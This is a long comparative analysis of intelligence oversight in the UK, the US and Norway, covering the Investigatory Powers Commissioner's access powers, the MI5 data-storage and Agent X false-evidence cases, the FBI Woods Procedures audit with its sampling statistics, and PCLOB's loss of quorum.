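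Agencies and companies must also assist with inspections, which can include giving access to "apparatus, systems or other facilities or services". The Commissioner can therefore see more than an auditor in Illinois, who is legally entitled only to "materials". However, the Act treats access to a system as help from the agency, whereas some foreign overseers search agency systems without staff assistance.

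The Commissioner must not do anything that he considers harmful to national security, or that would jeopardise an operation or unduly impede an agency's work. He makes this judgement himself, so an agency can't refuse a request simply by saying it is dangerous. The restriction doesn't apply when he and the other judges decide on warrants, or when he decides whether an error was serious.

The Foreign Office has disputed how far these rights extend. During an inspection of the department in November 2023, inspectors noticed that some applications for authorisations referred to documents they had not seen. The department refused their request for the documents. On 3 July 2024, the Foreign Secretary confirmed the refusal, saying the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. The department instead offered a summary of his conclusions, which it said "struck the right balance".

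No public authority had previously refused the Commissioner a document. Leveson reviewed the legal question himself, concluded that the minister was wrong, and made a formal request under his powers to compel disclosure. By then a general election had brought in a new Foreign Secretary, who handed over the documents in September 2024. IPCO drew the lesson that "it is for IPCO to determine the relevance of documents".

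The Commissioner got the documents after ten months, and a change of government may have helped. Section 235 sets no deadline and no penalty for refusal. If the new minister had also refused, the Commissioner would probably have had to go to court or complain publicly. He knew which documents to request only because the applications named them.

The Commissioner can also use section 235 to settle arguments about what an agency has to record. Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can ask American companies directly for stored data. Some companies hold little more than contact lists, while others return years of messages. IPCO thought MI5 was giving too little thought to this difference, and MI5 replied that the agreement required judges to consider only whether it was right to target the person. The Commissioner thought MI5 was wrong, but he avoided a long dispute by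 using section 235 to require every authority to state the period its request covered, which gave the judges the information they wanted whichever interpretation was correct.

Staff can also approach the Commissioner on their own initiative. Under section 237, a person who gives him information for his work does not breach a duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure, apart from those in data protection law. Current and former employees can therefore report a concern without first asking their agency. IPCO received three such disclosures in 2024. It found one unsubstantiated, closed another for lack of information, and was still investigating the third, about the prison service, when it wrote its report. Three is a small number for more than 600 authorities. Staff may have had few serious concerns, or they may not have known about the procedure or trusted it.

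### An inspection from plan to follow-up

IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024:

| Type of authority | Inspections |
|---|---|
| Police and other law enforcement | 157 |
| Local authorities | 84 |
| Prisons | 53 |
| Intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence | 36 |
| Departments that grant warrants | 4 |
| Other public authorities | 59 |

Each visit by a team counts separately, so the 36 inspections in the fourth row include repeated visits to the same few bodies. Inspectors may examine one power more than once a year if an agency uses it heavily or has complied poorly. Councils rarely use their powers, so each first sends IPCO a written account of its compliance, which IPCO uses to decide whether to inspect in person or remotely.

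During a visit, inspectors read records and question the people who made them. In 2024, for example, they visited every undercover policing unit in the country. They interviewed staff, completed a questionnaire written for the exercise and examined the files of selected operations. They generally found good compliance but made 17 recommendations, and the police's national lead for undercover work accepted them all.

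Inspectors cannot read everything, so they can miss faults. If an agency has 1,000 authorisations, 20 of them faulty, and an inspector reads 50 chosen at random, the chance that all 50 are sound is more than one in three. Inspectors are more likely to find faults if they choose the riskiest files, but they still depend on agencies to report faults themselves.

The Commissioner then sends the authority a report listing the points it must act on. In Scotland, inspectors examined how 11 prisons monitored prisoners' calls and letters between March and August 2024. They found that staff often worked without clear guidance, so the prison service couldn't show that its monitoring was necessary and proportionate. The Commissioner listed 12 actions, including introducing a standard way to tell prisoners about monitoring, and IPCO planned to check progress in 2025.

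The Commissioner can refuse a warrant but generally can't order an authority to fix its systems. The Commissioner's office (IPCO) had complained for years about the ageing computer system that police use to manage intercepted material. The Home Office planned a replacement for 2020, postponed it, and in July 2024 told IPCO it would no longer build one and police forces would have to find their own. IPCO called the lack of a full plan "unacceptable", and its chief executive continued to attend the programme's board as an observer.

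An adverse finding can also lead the government to change the rule. Under a code of practice, authorities were not to invite telecommunications companies to hand over communications data voluntarily by relying on exemptions from data protection law. In 2023, inspectors found that MI5 had arrangements with companies that might breach this rule, and that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, interpreted the code the same way. The agencies argued that customers could be expected to know about such disclosures because statutes permitted them. Leveson rejected this as "wholly unrealistic" and found that both agencies had made an error. He also accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable, because an agency often can't know in advance whether a company holds the data as communications data. The government removed the paragraph from the code in June 2025, which was a reasonable way to deal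 with a bad rule but did not improve the protection of customers' data.

IPCO's slowest follow-up concerned lost equipment. In 2023, it asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their USB sticks, laptops and other portable devices. Each agency was missing a considerable number of devices that might have held material classified up to top secret, though most were encrypted or protected by a PIN. Both agencies introduced better tracking, and IPCO kept the matter under review.

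*British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office's report for 2025, published on 29 October 2026. GCHQ estimated that it had lost data storage devices "in the thousands", and the Commissioner said GCHQ still didn't adequately understand how many were missing, where they were or whether it could recover them. GCHQ replied that its records were at fault and that it had acted on every recommendation. The Commissioner had the access and persistence to establish that there was a problem, but only GCHQ could count the devices.

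### Error reports and notice to those harmed

Section 235 also requires public authorities and telecommunications companies to report errors they know of. Under section 231, the Commissioner must tell the person affected if the error was serious and telling them is in the public interest. An error counts as serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of the person's human rights is not enough by itself.

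The Investigatory Powers Act forbids the Commissioner to tell a person about an error that is not serious enough. If police mistype a phone number, obtain a stranger's call records and delete them unread, the stranger will probably never learn of it. If the same mistake leads police to arrest the stranger, the Commissioner would have to consider telling them. He must first ask the authority that made the error for its views and weigh any damage that telling the person could do to national security, crime prevention or the economy. He must also tell anyone he notifies about their right to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about covert surveillance.

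The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 | 71 | 136 | 143 | 203 |
| Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) | 32 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| GCHQ | 55 | 82 | 59 | 116 |
| Total | 158 | 238 | 222 | 333 |

The number of reported errors is a poor measure of how well an agency behaves. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113 in a year because it had begun to check more carefully the reasons staff gave for their searches. Most of the errors were typing mistakes. In another case, MI5 discovered that staff still had access to a covert camera after permission for the surveillance had ended. It searched for similar cases and found ten more, which a less careful agency would have missed.

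Sometimes a rise in reported errors does indicate a problem. The National Crime Agency reported 47 errors in handling intercepted material, up from 18. Some were old mistakes the agency had found by investigating, but IPCO also blamed poor training and staff who had not followed guidance. The rate was not falling by the end of the year, and Leveson raised it with the agency's head.

IPCO found no serious errors by any authority in 2024. It found four for 2025, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

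Section 231 applies only where an authority failed to comply with a legal requirement, so it doesn't cover every kind of harm. According to Martin, the report for 2025 describes a GCHQ method for identifying unknown suspects that failed because one internet application worked in an unusual way. On five occasions, officers stopped innocent people at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometric data. IPCO thought GCHQ could not have foreseen this, and that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". If GCHQ broke no rule, the Commissioner had no duty under section 231 to tell these people why they had been stopped.

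### The annual report

Inspection reports go to the authority concerned, so the public learns what inspectors found mainly from the annual report. People can't get the rest through freedom of information requests, because Parliament gave IPCO's material an absolute exemption in 2024. Leveson says he still intends to be as open as security allows.

Section 234 requires the Commissioner to report to the Prime Minister as soon as reasonably practicable after each calendar year. The report must include, among other things, statistics on the use of the powers, the number of errors, the safeguards for journalists' and lawyers' material, and the office's resources. The Prime Minister must publish the report and lay it before Parliament.

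The Prime Minister may exclude any part of the Commissioner's report whose publication would, in the Prime Minister's opinion, be contrary to the public interest or harm national security, the prevention or detection of serious crime, the country's economic well-being, or the continued work of any authority the Commissioner oversees. The Prime Minister must first consult the Commissioner, and must tell Parliament whether anything has been left out.

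These grounds are broad. "Contrary to the public interest" could cover almost anything, and a Prime Minister could argue that an embarrassing finding would make an agency's work harder. The statement to Parliament need not give the reason for an exclusion or say whether the missing part matters to the conclusions. However, the Commissioner, unlike the attorney general in Illinois, will certainly have the full text and could object if the Prime Minister removed an important criticism.

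The report for 2024 took almost a year to reach the public. Leveson sent it to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, on 24 July 2025, and Starmer laid it before both Houses nearly five months later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). The Act sets no deadline for laying the report.

In earlier years, Leveson also wrote separately to the Prime Minister about details too sensitive to publish. He did not do so for 2024 because, after checks for accuracy and sensitivity, he could cover everything in the report itself. If such checks lead the Commissioner to change his draft, the statement to Parliament does not include the change, because it covers only what the Prime Minister later excludes from the report.

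The Commissioner may also write special reports on matters he thinks important, but he can publish them only if the Prime Minister asks him to. He therefore has less freedom to publish an urgent warning than a routine annual review.

### MI5's unlawful storage of data

For several years, MI5 kept material it had obtained under warrants in a computing environment it did not properly control. The law limits how many people may see such material and how many copies staff may make, and requires an agency to delete it once there is no good reason to keep it. MI5 couldn't be sure it was meeting these conditions.

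MI5 knew of the risk by January 2018 but did not report it to the Commissioner until February 2019. Sir Adrian Fulford, then Commissioner, sent inspectors. In April 2019, he concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and had given inaccurate assurances to the judges who approved its warrants. The judges had therefore relied on a false description of MI5's safeguards when deciding whether they were adequate.

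MI5 needed approval from Fulford's office for new warrants, so he could do more than criticise. He demanded stronger evidence of compliance than usual before the judges would approve them, and compared this to "special measures", the British term for close supervision of a failing school or hospital. The government then told Parliament in May 2019 that there had been a problem, but gave few details.

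Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that made more information public. In January 2023, the Tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019 because of serious failings in its safeguards. It also found that successive Home Secretaries had approved warrants from late 2016 without making adequate enquiries, despite signs that MI5 was not complying. It declined to quash the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data.

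The Commissioner had full legal access for part of this period, and his inspectors visited MI5 regularly. IPCO's table of MI5's past errors has a category for computer system faults, which shows none for 2017 or 2018 and 13 for 2019. A reader of the earlier figures would have thought MI5's systems were sound in years when they were operating unlawfully.

A right to information is of limited use to an overseer who doesn't know what to ask. Inspectors can read a warrant and find it lawful without learning what happened to the data afterwards. IPCO's later inspections look at this more closely, and in 2024 they covered how police forces keep and delete covertly obtained material. Inspectors found weak policies, poor training and no internal audits in many forces.

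### False evidence about Agent X

MI5 used a neo-Nazi, known as Agent X, as an informant. His former partner, known in court as Beth, accused him of abusing her. MI5 told courts in sworn evidence that, in this case, it had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying that anyone is an informant. But *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026) reports that an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist investigating X that X was an informant.

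MI5 also misled the Commissioner's office (IPCO). According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, an early draft of an IPCO report on MI5's handling of X contradicted what MI5 had told the court. MI5 then gave IPCO false information, and the final report left out the contradiction. MI5's head later apologised to IPCO.

This failure differed from the one over data storage because IPCO had drafted a version that conflicted with MI5's evidence, then replaced it after hearing from the agency. Most auditors, including METR, let the audited body comment on a draft because outsiders make mistakes. But an auditor should see evidence for a correction before changing a finding, particularly if the original finding was inconvenient for the audited body.

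The BBC revealed that MI5 had given false evidence to three courts. Two inquiries, one internal and one commissioned by the Home Secretary, then cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing. On 2 July 2025, the High Court rejected both. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* reports that the judges found "serious procedural deficiencies" in MI5's investigations and said "we cannot rely on their conclusions". They wanted a new, independent investigation and recommended that the Commissioner lead it.

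The Tribunal agreed on 30 July and, according to IPCO (2025), formally asked the Commissioner to answer several questions about MI5's compliance with its duties. The matter went beyond his routine work, so the Prime Minister used section 230 of the Act to direct him to investigate. The Commissioner received the direction on 15 September. Its terms of reference covered how MI5 had come to give false evidence to the High Court and the Tribunal.

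The choice of investigator was a little awkward because the Commissioner's office was examining events in which it had been involved. Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025) records the High Court's finding that MI5 had misled the Commissioner too. However, his office was independent of MI5, had staff who could read secret material, and could compel disclosure. A new inquiry would have needed time to acquire all of this.

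Sir John Goldring, the Deputy Commissioner, led the work with a small team. By December, he had obtained and read a great many documents beyond those given to the courts, according to IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2025). Section 235 already gave him the power to obtain them.

The full report went to the government and the courts on 6 July 2026, so the judges whom MI5 had misled could read the secret findings in full. Two days later, the Commissioner sent the government an open version that had passed security checks. IPCO (2026) explained at the time that he then had to wait for the Prime Minister's decision on publication. The open version came out on 16 July, ten days after the full report was delivered.

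IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) reports "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. Nobody had obtained proper authorisation to depart from the policy of neither confirming nor denying. Lawless quotes the finding that MI5 had repeatedly given "a false account" of what happened. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5. MI5 had already apologised to Beth and paid her compensation.

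A journalist uncovered the false evidence, which the judges and inspectors had missed. He could do so because he had taken part in the conversations and did not depend on MI5's account of them. The Commissioner's powers worked well once he had a specific allegation and independent evidence for it.

### Agencies' own use of AI

In 2024, IPCO decided which uses of AI fall within its remit and published the document "Scope of Interest in AI". Inspectors now use a framework to identify these uses during visits. The Commissioner has no general authority over AI in government, so he can examine a model only where it affects the use of investigatory powers. For example, he could ask about a tool that picks out suspects from intercepted messages, but not about one that helps a council sort planning applications.

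Training data have already caused disagreement. Amendments to the Act that took effect in October 2024 created a lighter regime for bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Judges can approve whole categories of such data at once. The government's draft code of practice suggested that an agency's purpose, such as building and testing machine learning models, could help decide whether a dataset qualified.

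IPCO agreed that the purpose was relevant but said it could count against the agency. People who post holiday photographs online might not mind if an agency kept copies, but they might well object if it used them to train a face recognition model. After seeing some draft applications, IPCO also raised concerns about how agencies had defined the categories. The Commissioner can influence such uses early because agencies need a judge's approval first. Once an agency had trained the model, an inspector would find it much harder to undo the harm.

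Another part of the amended Act lets agencies search datasets held by other organisations without taking a copy, a new power that will leave inspectors little to examine. IPCO warned that auditing these searches may often be technically impossible, or undesirable because a record in the other organisation's system could reveal whom the agency is interested in. With AI, an agency could make far more of these searches than its staff could by hand, and inspectors might have no complete log to check.

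Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, argues that the Investigatory Powers Act "leaves serious gaps" in the regulation of AI. According to the report, agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, profile people and find key information in large collections. It also points out that agencies can be exempt from some data protection, human rights and equality safeguards. Its account of agencies' AI use is partly inference, but if it is right, the Commissioner's inspections may be one of the few outside checks on these tools.

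Leveson has said that his office needs more technical expertise because of AI, at a time when its budget has fallen. The GCHQ method that led to the five wrongful stops may not have involved AI, but an AI tool could fail in the same way, working on ordinary cases but misleading analysts about an unusual one. An inspector who checked only the warrants and the recorded reasons for each search would miss the fault. To find it, the inspector would have to test the tool on cases with known answers.

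## US inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The United States has no single counterpart to Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner. An inspector general works inside one department and reports to that department's head and to Congress. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a separate agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes across the government. Both have a legal right to see secret records. The Justice Department's Inspector General spent six years in a dispute over that right. In January 2025, the Board lost its quorum, the minimum membership it needs for formal decisions.

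### An auditor inside the Justice Department

The Inspector General Act of 1978 created independent offices inside many federal agencies. An inspector general audits the agency's programmes, investigates misconduct by its staff and recommends improvements. The office can issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. The agency can't give it programmes to run, so it seldom has to audit its own work.

An agency head has general supervision of the inspector general but usually may not stop an audit. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015), an inspector general must keep both the agency head and Congress informed of serious problems. An agency head who ignores a finding therefore can't keep it from Congress.

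The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, got an inspector general only in 1988. From the start, the Attorney General, who leads the department, has controlled any of the inspector general's audits that need sensitive information about matters such as current investigations or undercover operations. The Attorney General can stop such an audit to prevent disclosure of the information or serious harm to the national interest.

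### The FBI's objections

For its first 22 years, the Inspector General's office received sensitive records without dispute. In *Obstructing Oversight* (2014), Michael Horowitz, who became Inspector General in 2012, counted at least ten major reviews that had used them. Under one of his predecessors, the office read FBI investigative files, without screening by the FBI, to learn how the bureau had failed to catch Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for Moscow.

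In 2010 and 2011, FBI lawyers concluded that other laws barred the FBI from handing over the contents of wiretaps, credit information it had obtained with national security letters (a type of written demand), and evidence from grand juries, which meet in secret to decide whether to bring charges. The lawyers also listed about ten more categories that might be off limits, including medical records, information about sources and anything covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

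In *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*, Grassley connected the change to the Inspector General's criticism of the FBI, noting that it came after the office had exposed the FBI's misuse of "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency to get phone records. The timing is suspicious, but the lawyers also had a real legal problem, because an official who disclosed protected material without authority could face disciplinary action, a lawsuit or, in some cases, criminal penalties.

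The Attorney General or the deputy could resolve each dispute by granting permission, but only after finding that the Inspector General's review would help them manage the department. If Horowitz wanted to examine a decision by the Attorney General's own office, he might have to persuade the Attorney General that this would be useful. At the time, he was less like an overseer with a legal right of access than like METR at Anthropic, which can see only what the company agrees to show.

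Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, said his office eventually got the records every time, but sometimes after months of delay. The affected reviews included those of information sharing before the Boston Marathon bombing and of alleged retaliation against FBI whistleblowers. The Department of Justice's *Inspector General Access* (2015) likewise says the department knew of no case in which the office had sought the three kinds of record and never received them, and that the FBI had supplied nearly 400,000 pages and 136,000 emails in a year.

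These accounts are compatible because an agency can obstruct an audit by delaying documents without ever refusing them outright. The number of documents an agency provides is also a poor measure of access if the missing records are the ones the auditor needs most.

Horowitz pointed out that the department gave its less independent reviewers easier access to records. The Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers and answers to its leadership, continued to receive grand jury and wiretap material without objection.

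### Why "all records" did not mean all records

The 1978 Act gave inspectors general access to "all records" of their agency that related to their work. In May 2014, the Deputy Attorney General asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether this phrase overrode the three secrecy laws. The office concluded in July 2015 that it did not.

The Office of Legal Counsel first looked for exceptions in the secrecy laws themselves and found that these exceptions covered most of Horowitz's requests. For example, officials could give him wiretap material if it would help him or them carry out duties related to law enforcement, including supervision. The exceptions did not cover a routine financial audit or a review with little connection to criminal law enforcement.

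For the remaining requests, the lawyers applied two rules of interpretation. Congress must speak clearly to override a law that protects highly sensitive private information, and a specific law normally prevails over a general one. The 1978 Act mentioned neither wiretaps nor grand juries. It also lacked a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law", which Congress often uses to make one statute override others.

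Horowitz had argued that Congress had already addressed sensitive material by giving the Attorney General the power to stop audits. Since Congress had written one detailed exception to "all records", he saw no reason to infer others. The Office of Legal Counsel called his office's arguments "substantial", but did not think they established the clear statement from Congress that it required.

Giving an overseer access to "all" records doesn't settle what an official should do when another law makes it an offence to disclose one of them. Horowitz reported that preliminary research had found more than 1,000 laws with disclosure restrictions, so the opinion could affect every inspector general. The Commerce Department's inspector general had already had to abandon an audit after the department's lawyers raised a similar objection. The Intercept's *Justice Department Watchdog Fears Redaction Creep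 Will Obstruct Oversight* (2015) describes the worry that the FBI would comb through its documents before letting the Inspector General see them.

According to the Department of Justice, after the opinion staff no longer needed approval from the department's leadership to give the Inspector General wiretap and credit material. Grand jury material still required a prosecutor's decision. Horowitz objected that employees of the audited department would still decide whether his requests qualified.

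### How Congress restored access

Congress first tried to settle the matter in December 2014, when it barred the department from spending money to deny the Inspector General timely access, except under an express limit in the 1978 Act. The FBI did not change its position, and the Office of Legal Counsel later decided that this provision was not clear enough either.

Congress then reworded the provision for the 2016 budget. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) concluded that the department "may (and must) disregard" the three secrecy laws when it answered the Inspector General's requests. The same office had reached the opposite conclusion nine months earlier on different wording, which suggests that its lawyers were not simply looking for reasons to refuse. But the new provision would expire at the end of the fiscal year.

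The *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* solved the problem permanently by giving inspectors general timely access to all records "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A later law can limit that access only if it expressly mentions the inspector general and the limit. Officials can no longer withhold a file by citing an old secrecy rule in another statute.

The Attorney General can still bar the Justice Department's Inspector General from seeing information in the sensitive categories listed since 1988, if this is necessary to prevent its disclosure or significant harm to the national interest. Other inspectors general must request grand jury material through the Attorney General, who has 15 days to decide. The Attorney General may refuse only on five listed grounds and must explain a refusal to committees of Congress.

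The Act also requires inspectors general to describe in their regular reports any attempt to interfere with their independence, including significant delays in access, and to give the agency's justification for those delays. They must post recommendations for corrective action online within three days of sending them to the agency's head, but may not publish information that is secret under other laws.

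### The audit of 29 surveillance applications

The restored access allowed a detailed check of the FBI's most secret paperwork. To wiretap or search a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States, the FBI usually needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The judges hear only the government's side, and the target can almost never challenge the order later, so the court depends on the FBI to state the facts correctly.

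In 2000, the court complained of errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded with the "Woods Procedures", which require the agent on the case to compile a file with a supporting document for every fact in the application. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form. The FBI's standard is that applications should be "scrupulously accurate".

In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, found serious errors in all four applications to surveil one US citizen during the FBI's investigation of links between Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. The Justice Department later accepted that at least two had lacked sufficient grounds. Horowitz then began a wider audit to find out whether this case was unusual.

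The auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700 that those offices had submitted over five years. They compared each statement in an application with the documents in its file. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported the first results after about three months, before the full audit was finished. The FBI could not find the original files for four applications, and for three of them it did not know whether a file had ever existed. All 25 files the auditors could read had problems, with about 20 per file on average and around 65 in the worst.

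Four days after the memorandum, the court ordered the government to examine the 29 applications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the Justice Department ultimately admitted 209 errors in 27 of them. The department considered four of the errors "material", meaning capable of influencing the court's decision, but said that none had undermined the grounds for surveillance. In one of the four, the FBI had told the court that a target supported an organisation, without saying that the target had voiced that support to provoke the police.

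The department classified the other 205 errors as follows:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the source document | 93 | Wrong country given for a target's trip |
| Wrong date | 42 | Review of records dated November instead of July |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| Fact with no support | 17 | Unproven claim that information came from a relative |
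| Wrong source named | 15 | Informant's report described as a social media search |

The auditors found a separate set of 209 statements that lacked proper support in the file, though the FBI later found support elsewhere. The FBI also searched for the files behind more than 7,000 applications. At least 183 files were missing or incomplete, including the four from the sample.

The auditors did not judge whether errors were material, so the department that had submitted the applications made that decision. The auditors also did not look for important facts that the FBI had left out, so an application could match its file perfectly and still mislead the court.

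### What a sample of 29 can show

If a tenth of all files are defective, the chance that 29 randomly chosen files are all sound is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 5%. An auditor who found nothing wrong in 29 random files could therefore be fairly confident that fewer than a tenth were defective, but could not rule out a rarer problem.

| Share of files with a defect | Chance that 29 random files all look clean | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding a defect |
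|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 75% | 299 |

The table assumes that the auditor recognises every defect and picks files at random. Horowitz's auditors instead chose applications that roughly matched the mix of terrorism and espionage cases, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General warns that the results cannot be projected onto all applications.

Four of the 29 files (14%) were missing, but the FBI's own search found fewer than 3% missing or incomplete. At that rate, a random sample of 29 would contain four or more such files less than 1% of the time. The eight offices may have kept worse records than the rest. The FBI's figure is also a minimum, because its offices reported their results in hundreds of documents with no common format.

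The choice of sample is a weaker explanation for the finding that all 25 available files had problems. The auditors did not pick the files because they suspected problems, and they found problems in all eight offices. If half of the FBI's files had been free of problems, the chance that 25 files picked at random would all have problems would be about 1 in 33 million.

The result seems less alarming when errors are counted per fact instead of per file. The first 14 applications that the FBI reviewed for the court contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it flagged 64, or 2.4%. An average application had about 190 statements. If each had an independent 2.4% chance of being wrong, only about one application in a hundred would have no errors. Nearly every application can therefore contain a mistake even when almost all the facts are right, so an auditor should report both rates.

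### The response to the audit

After the 2019 report, the FBI's director acknowledged the problems and ordered more than 40 corrective actions. The FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division, which files the applications, agreed to all ten recommendations in the 2021 audit. By the time it was published, they had done enough for the Inspector General to close five of them.

The FBI's public statements were more defensive. In July 2020 it said the 201 minor errors known by then included misspelled words and "slight date inaccuracies". The Inspector General replied that 124 of them were not typing mistakes or wrong dates. The FBI also told the court that it had "accounted for" all its files, but did not say how many it had just rebuilt because they were missing or incomplete. Outsiders could correct these impressions only because the Inspector General had seen the records and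 could publish the counts.

Some FBI staff thought the auditors were asking for the wrong thing, and one field office complained of having to create "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of concentrating on facts that mattered. The concern is fair, since agents have limited time and most of the errors were small, but staff were not reliable judges of what mattered. In 30 cases, field offices denied an error that the National Security Division later confirmed, and one of those errors was material.

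The FBI and the division had run their own accuracy reviews for years. In the eight offices, these reviews had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, and the reviewers had called none of them material. Nobody at FBI headquarters had studied the results for patterns. The reviewers also told offices in advance which application they would check, so agents could collect missing documents before the visit. Horowitz's auditors tested the files as agents had left them. The division has since said it will stop giving advance notice for its regular reviews.

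### A board outside the agencies

An inspector general usually examines one department, but a surveillance programme may involve several. In 2007, Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency to review counter-terrorism work across the executive branch. The President appoints its five members for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

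By law, the Board may see all relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones, and interview the agency's staff. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the Board reports this to the agency's head, who must ensure that the Board gets what it needs. To obtain documents from people outside the government, the Board must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. Its access to classified records must be "consistent with applicable law", a phrase an agency could use to make the kind of argument the FBI made against Horowitz.

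The Board must report to Congress and the President at least twice a year. Its reports must be unclassified where possible, with a classified annex if necessary, and it must publish them as far as secrecy rules allow. The Board can't declassify anything itself, so it drafts a report from classified material, the agencies check the draft, and the Board asks them to release particular facts. In Britain, by contrast, the Prime Minister decides what to exclude from the Commissioner's report.

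The Board's January 2014 report covered the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which the contractor Edward Snowden had revealed the previous June. The members compared the government's claims of success with classified briefings and documents. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. They also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

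Six months later, the Board reported on Section 702, the law under which agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad with help from American companies. It found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but recommended more protection for Americans whose messages are also collected. At the Board's request, the agencies declassified more than 100 facts for the report, so readers could learn how the collection worked from an official account instead of leaks. The agencies may have cooperated partly because the facts supported a favourable conclusion.

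The Board published another public report on Section 702 in September 2023, again using classified records. Three members recommended requiring court approval for searches of the collected messages for information about Americans, and two disagreed. Congress renewed the law in April 2024 without this requirement. The Board can bring facts into a public debate, but Congress and the agencies do not have to follow its advice.

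### The loss of the Board's quorum

One of the Board's five seats was already vacant in January 2025 when President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members. That left one Republican member, two short of a quorum. The Board kept its legal right to records and its staff could continue existing work, but it could no longer open new reviews or issue reports in its own name.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Ed Felten, sued. The Board's statute sets the length of a term but doesn't say when the President may remove a member. In May 2025, a federal district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful, reasoning that the Board could not do the independent work Congress had given it if the President could remove members at will. On 1 July 2025, an appeals court suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal.

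Like the dispute over "all records", this one was about something Congress had not written down. The British law is more explicit and normally requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament to remove the Commissioner early. Inspectors general had little more security than the Board's members. A few days before he dismissed those members, Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general, though not Horowitz, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

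## Oversight bodies in Norway, the Netherlands and Canada

Many overseers depend on an agency's staff to retrieve records, as the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner does when he inspects on request. Norway and the Netherlands let their overseers search the agencies' computer systems themselves, which is called direct system access. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a broad legal right to information but has had trouble getting what it needs from the country's signals intelligence agency.

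### Norway's right of access

The EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security, oversees all of Norway's secret services. Parliament elects its seven members and cannot choose anyone who has worked in the services. Five of the current members come from politics, and the other two are experts in law and technology. The chair works about 30% of full-time hours and each other member about 20%, so a permanent secretariat does much of the work.

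The Oversight Act lets the committee demand access to archives, registers, premises and installations of all kinds. The committee decides what it needs to see, and its decision binds the service. A head of service who disagrees can lodge a protest, which the committee must include with its annual report. In a dispute like the British Commissioner's with the Foreign Office, a Norwegian service would normally have to hand over the documents first and protest afterwards.

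Norway's EOS Committee can search the systems of the services it oversees directly and doesn't tell them what it searched for, according to its *Annual report for 2025* (2026). In a letter attached to the committee's *Special report from the Parliament Appointed Committee for Intelligence Oversight* (2025), the head of the Norwegian Intelligence Service, which works abroad, wrote that the committee and its secretariat have their own access cards to the service's premises and a dedicated room with several workstations connected to its systems.

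The committee can't see the intelligence service's "particularly sensitive information", which covers the identities of human sources, specially protected officials of foreign partners, plans for resisting an occupation of Norway, and the most delicate operations abroad. Parliament set this limit in 1999 and upheld it in 2017, but never wrote it into the Oversight Act, so anyone reading only the Act would overestimate the committee's access. The service regularly tells the committee how much material falls into the category, and the committee can read a file once it no longer qualifies. The committee also can't demand ministries' internal documents.

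### What the Norwegian committee found

In 2025, PST, Norway's police security service, published an article on its intranet that contained information about a former source. The EOS Committee criticised PST and expected it to remove the information. PST replied that it took the matter seriously and would learn from it. Two months later, the committee discovered that the article was still there. PST then took it down and blamed technical problems for the delay. The committee doesn't describe how it checked, but it could hardly have discovered this without seeing the intranet itself. An overseer that relied on correspondence might have closed the case after PST's first reply.

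The committee also found that PST still held metadata (such as who communicated and when) from hundreds of conversations between lawyers and clients, which it had a duty to delete. PST had deleted the material by December 2025.

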